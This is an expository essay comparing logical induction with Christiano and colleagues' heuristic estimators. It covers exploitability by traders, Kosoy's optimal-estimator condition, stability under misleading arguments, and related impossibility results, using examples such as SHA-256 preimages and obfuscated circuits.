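SHA-256 is a widely used function that turns its input into 256 bits that look random. One of Christiano and colleagues' examples is whether any 256-bit input produces 256 zeros. If each of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs has an independent chance of 2⁻²⁵⁶, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. This estimate is available now, but a logical inductor isn't guaranteed to give a similar one before the question is settled. Its price for the claim must eventually approach 0 or 1 because the axioms settle the question, but settling it could take a search through all 2²⁵⁶ inputs. Until then the price could stay at 1 cent, because a trader who bought shares throughout would make only a finite profit, which the logical induction criterion allows.

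A market can help only through a family of similar questions. We might ask, for each k, whether some k-bit input makes the first k bits of the output all zeros. The same calculation gives about 63% for every k except very small ones, and a computer can settle each case up to about k = 40 by trying at most about a trillion inputs. If the answers showed no pattern, they would support a price near 63 cents for later cases. But k = 256 is only one member of the family, and the logical induction criterion allows the market to badly misprice any finite number of members.

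Fixing a date doesn't help either, because the constant C has no general bound. Garrabrant and colleagues construct their inductor by listing the efficient traders and taking more of them into account each day. If the k-th trader on the list starts with 2⁻ᵏ dollars, the total at risk stays below $1. In the example with prices stuck at 50 cents, the trader's wealth doubles about every 72 bets, so if it is the thousandth on the list, it needs about 72,000 settled bets to reach $1. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical, with poor bounds on how fast its good properties appear.

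### Trading as a test of estimators

Christiano and colleagues suggest that theories of induction can help set a standard for judging estimators. If so, an obvious candidate is resistance to exploitation. For example, an estimator could be required to buy or sell, at its own estimate, a contract that pays the true value of a quantity.

Several of the six requirements then rule out certain profits for traders. If the estimate of the number 3 is 2, a trader buys the contract for 2 and collects 3. If linearity fails, a trader can buy the parts and sell the whole, or the reverse. The cumulant estimate of −1.2 for the average of a square means that the estimator would pay a trader 1.2 to accept something worth at least 0. If repeating an old argument raises an estimate from 0.3 to 0.4, a trader can buy, repeat the argument and sell. An estimator that allows even one certain profit fails these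 requirements, whereas a logical inductor can allow any finite number.

A trader can sometimes make a certain profit from an estimator whether the argument that moves its estimate is relevant or irrelevant. In one variant of Neyman's estimator, adding irrelevant inequalities moved an estimate from 0.50 to 0.56, so a trader could buy, present the inequalities and sell at the higher price. A trader with a genuine proof that the estimator lacks can profit in the same way. Eells made this point about bookmakers who know one more logical fact than their customers. An estimator can also violate the presumption of independence without allowing a certain profit. If A and B each have probability 1/2 and the estimator gives "A and B" 0.4, no combination of bets on the three guarantees a profit.

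To go beyond guaranteed profits, we need counterparts to logical induction's days and traders. A day is most naturally a stage at which the estimator receives more arguments. But if traders can choose the arguments, they can exploit a sensible deductive estimator. Two advocates could use true calculations to move its estimate for the infinite sum of signs back and forth between 10 and −10. A trader who did the same could buy at −10 and sell at 10, making 20 on each full swing without ever holding more than one contract.

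A logical inductor avoids this because its traders cannot control what the deductive process publishes. An estimator would need a similar fixed schedule of arguments, which traders could anticipate but not change.

Deciding which traders to admit is harder. Suppose the task is to predict a given circuit's output on a given input, for a mixture of obfuscated circuits. Half of them always output 1, and the other half output 0 and 1 about equally often. A deductive estimator that has found no structure in a circuit returns 1/2. A trader can run each circuit on 20 other inputs and buy a share whenever all the outputs are 1. It will buy for nearly every constant circuit and almost never for the others, so it makes 50 cents on about half of the questions, or 25 cents a question on average. The estimator can stop this only by accepting sampled outputs as evidence about other inputs, which a deductive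 estimator does not do.

Requiring that no efficient trader can exploit an estimator is the wrong standard if the estimator is meant to explain. We could consider only traders that reason deductively, but nobody has the definition of deduction this would require.

Kosoy's condition for optimal estimators leads to the same difficulty because it is in effect a trading condition. Someone who sells S shares at the estimate P, each of which pays the right answer f, makes a profit of (P − f) × S, and the condition keeps the average of this profit close to 0. In the number plate example, the test for multiples of 7 amounts to selling "this number is prime" at 24 cents whenever 7 divides the number, which earns an average of about 3.4 cents a question. The trader who runs circuits on 20 inputs is also an efficient test, with an average profit of 0.25.

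Kosoy's condition and the logical induction criterion add up profits differently. Kosoy's condition averages them over a distribution of questions of each size, and the right answer counts even if nobody can ever prove it. Its test programs have bounded outputs but no budget, so they cannot go bankrupt. The logical induction criterion follows one history of prices, limits losses, and values holdings only by what the deductive process has published. A result about a family of number plates therefore does not carry over to prices unless somebody specifies the order of the questions and when each answer arrives.

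Christiano and colleagues judge an estimator by stability rather than profit. Misleading arguments should not move its estimate far from the one that a convincing argument supports. How much movement is acceptable depends on the example. For the SHA-256 question, they say it is easy to find arguments that change the estimate by about 2⁻²⁵⁶, but finding one that changes it by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major discovery in cryptanalysis. An estimator could have the expected answers to any published examples built in, so they planned to keep a large private set for testing.

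This standard involves no betting, so it avoids the sampling trader, but it relies on mathematicians to say which arguments are convincing. The Alignment Research Center's later conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is closer to a market with a single rival, a sampler with the same computing budget. Competing against that one rival seems better than admitting every efficient trader, because the rival is clearly specified and anyone can measure the result.

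### Impossibility results and doubts

Some impossibility results carry over. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a 2013 proof by Will Sawin and Abram Demski that no computable process can approximate credences that are non-dogmatic, satisfy the Gaifman condition and are coherent in even a weak sense. The theorem is about probability distributions over sentences, but it also applies to logical inductors. They are computable, non-dogmatic and coherent in the limit, so they cannot satisfy the Gaifman condition. The theorem does not rule out a deductive estimator, which is dogmatic. But this exemption is useful only if the estimator is sound, and Christiano and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove soundness.

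Garrabrant and colleagues also describe their approach as similar in spirit to probabilistic numerics, but they note that probabilistic numerics answers individual numerical questions, while a logical inductor prices every sentence in a language. If a program turns the result of a Bayesian quadrature into a probability that an integral exceeds some threshold, a trader can use it to bet under the same conditions as a heuristic estimator. By the trading argument, the total squared error of the inductor's prices on those bets then stays within a constant of the quadrature's. This result does not support the error bar for any particular integral.

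Researchers on each side have reasons to doubt that the other theory meets their needs. Christiano and colleagues compare logical induction to training a neural network to predict which mathematical statements are true. The network might well become a good heuristic estimator, but they want to know what it would have learned, which a description of the training process does not explain. The trading result supports this objection because the bound on squared error is the same whether the estimator reasons from structure or has copied a pattern.

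Someone who wants credences about everything could reply that estimators may never be very useful. Paul Christiano himself thinks that explanations will probably be much harder to find than regularities, and one critic of the no-coincidence conjecture doubted that most mathematical truths have short explanations. If the critic is right, deductive traders will have few explanations to trade on. A logical inductor's prices would be no worse, because they only have to keep up with whichever efficient traders do well, and some of those would trade on patterns without explanations.
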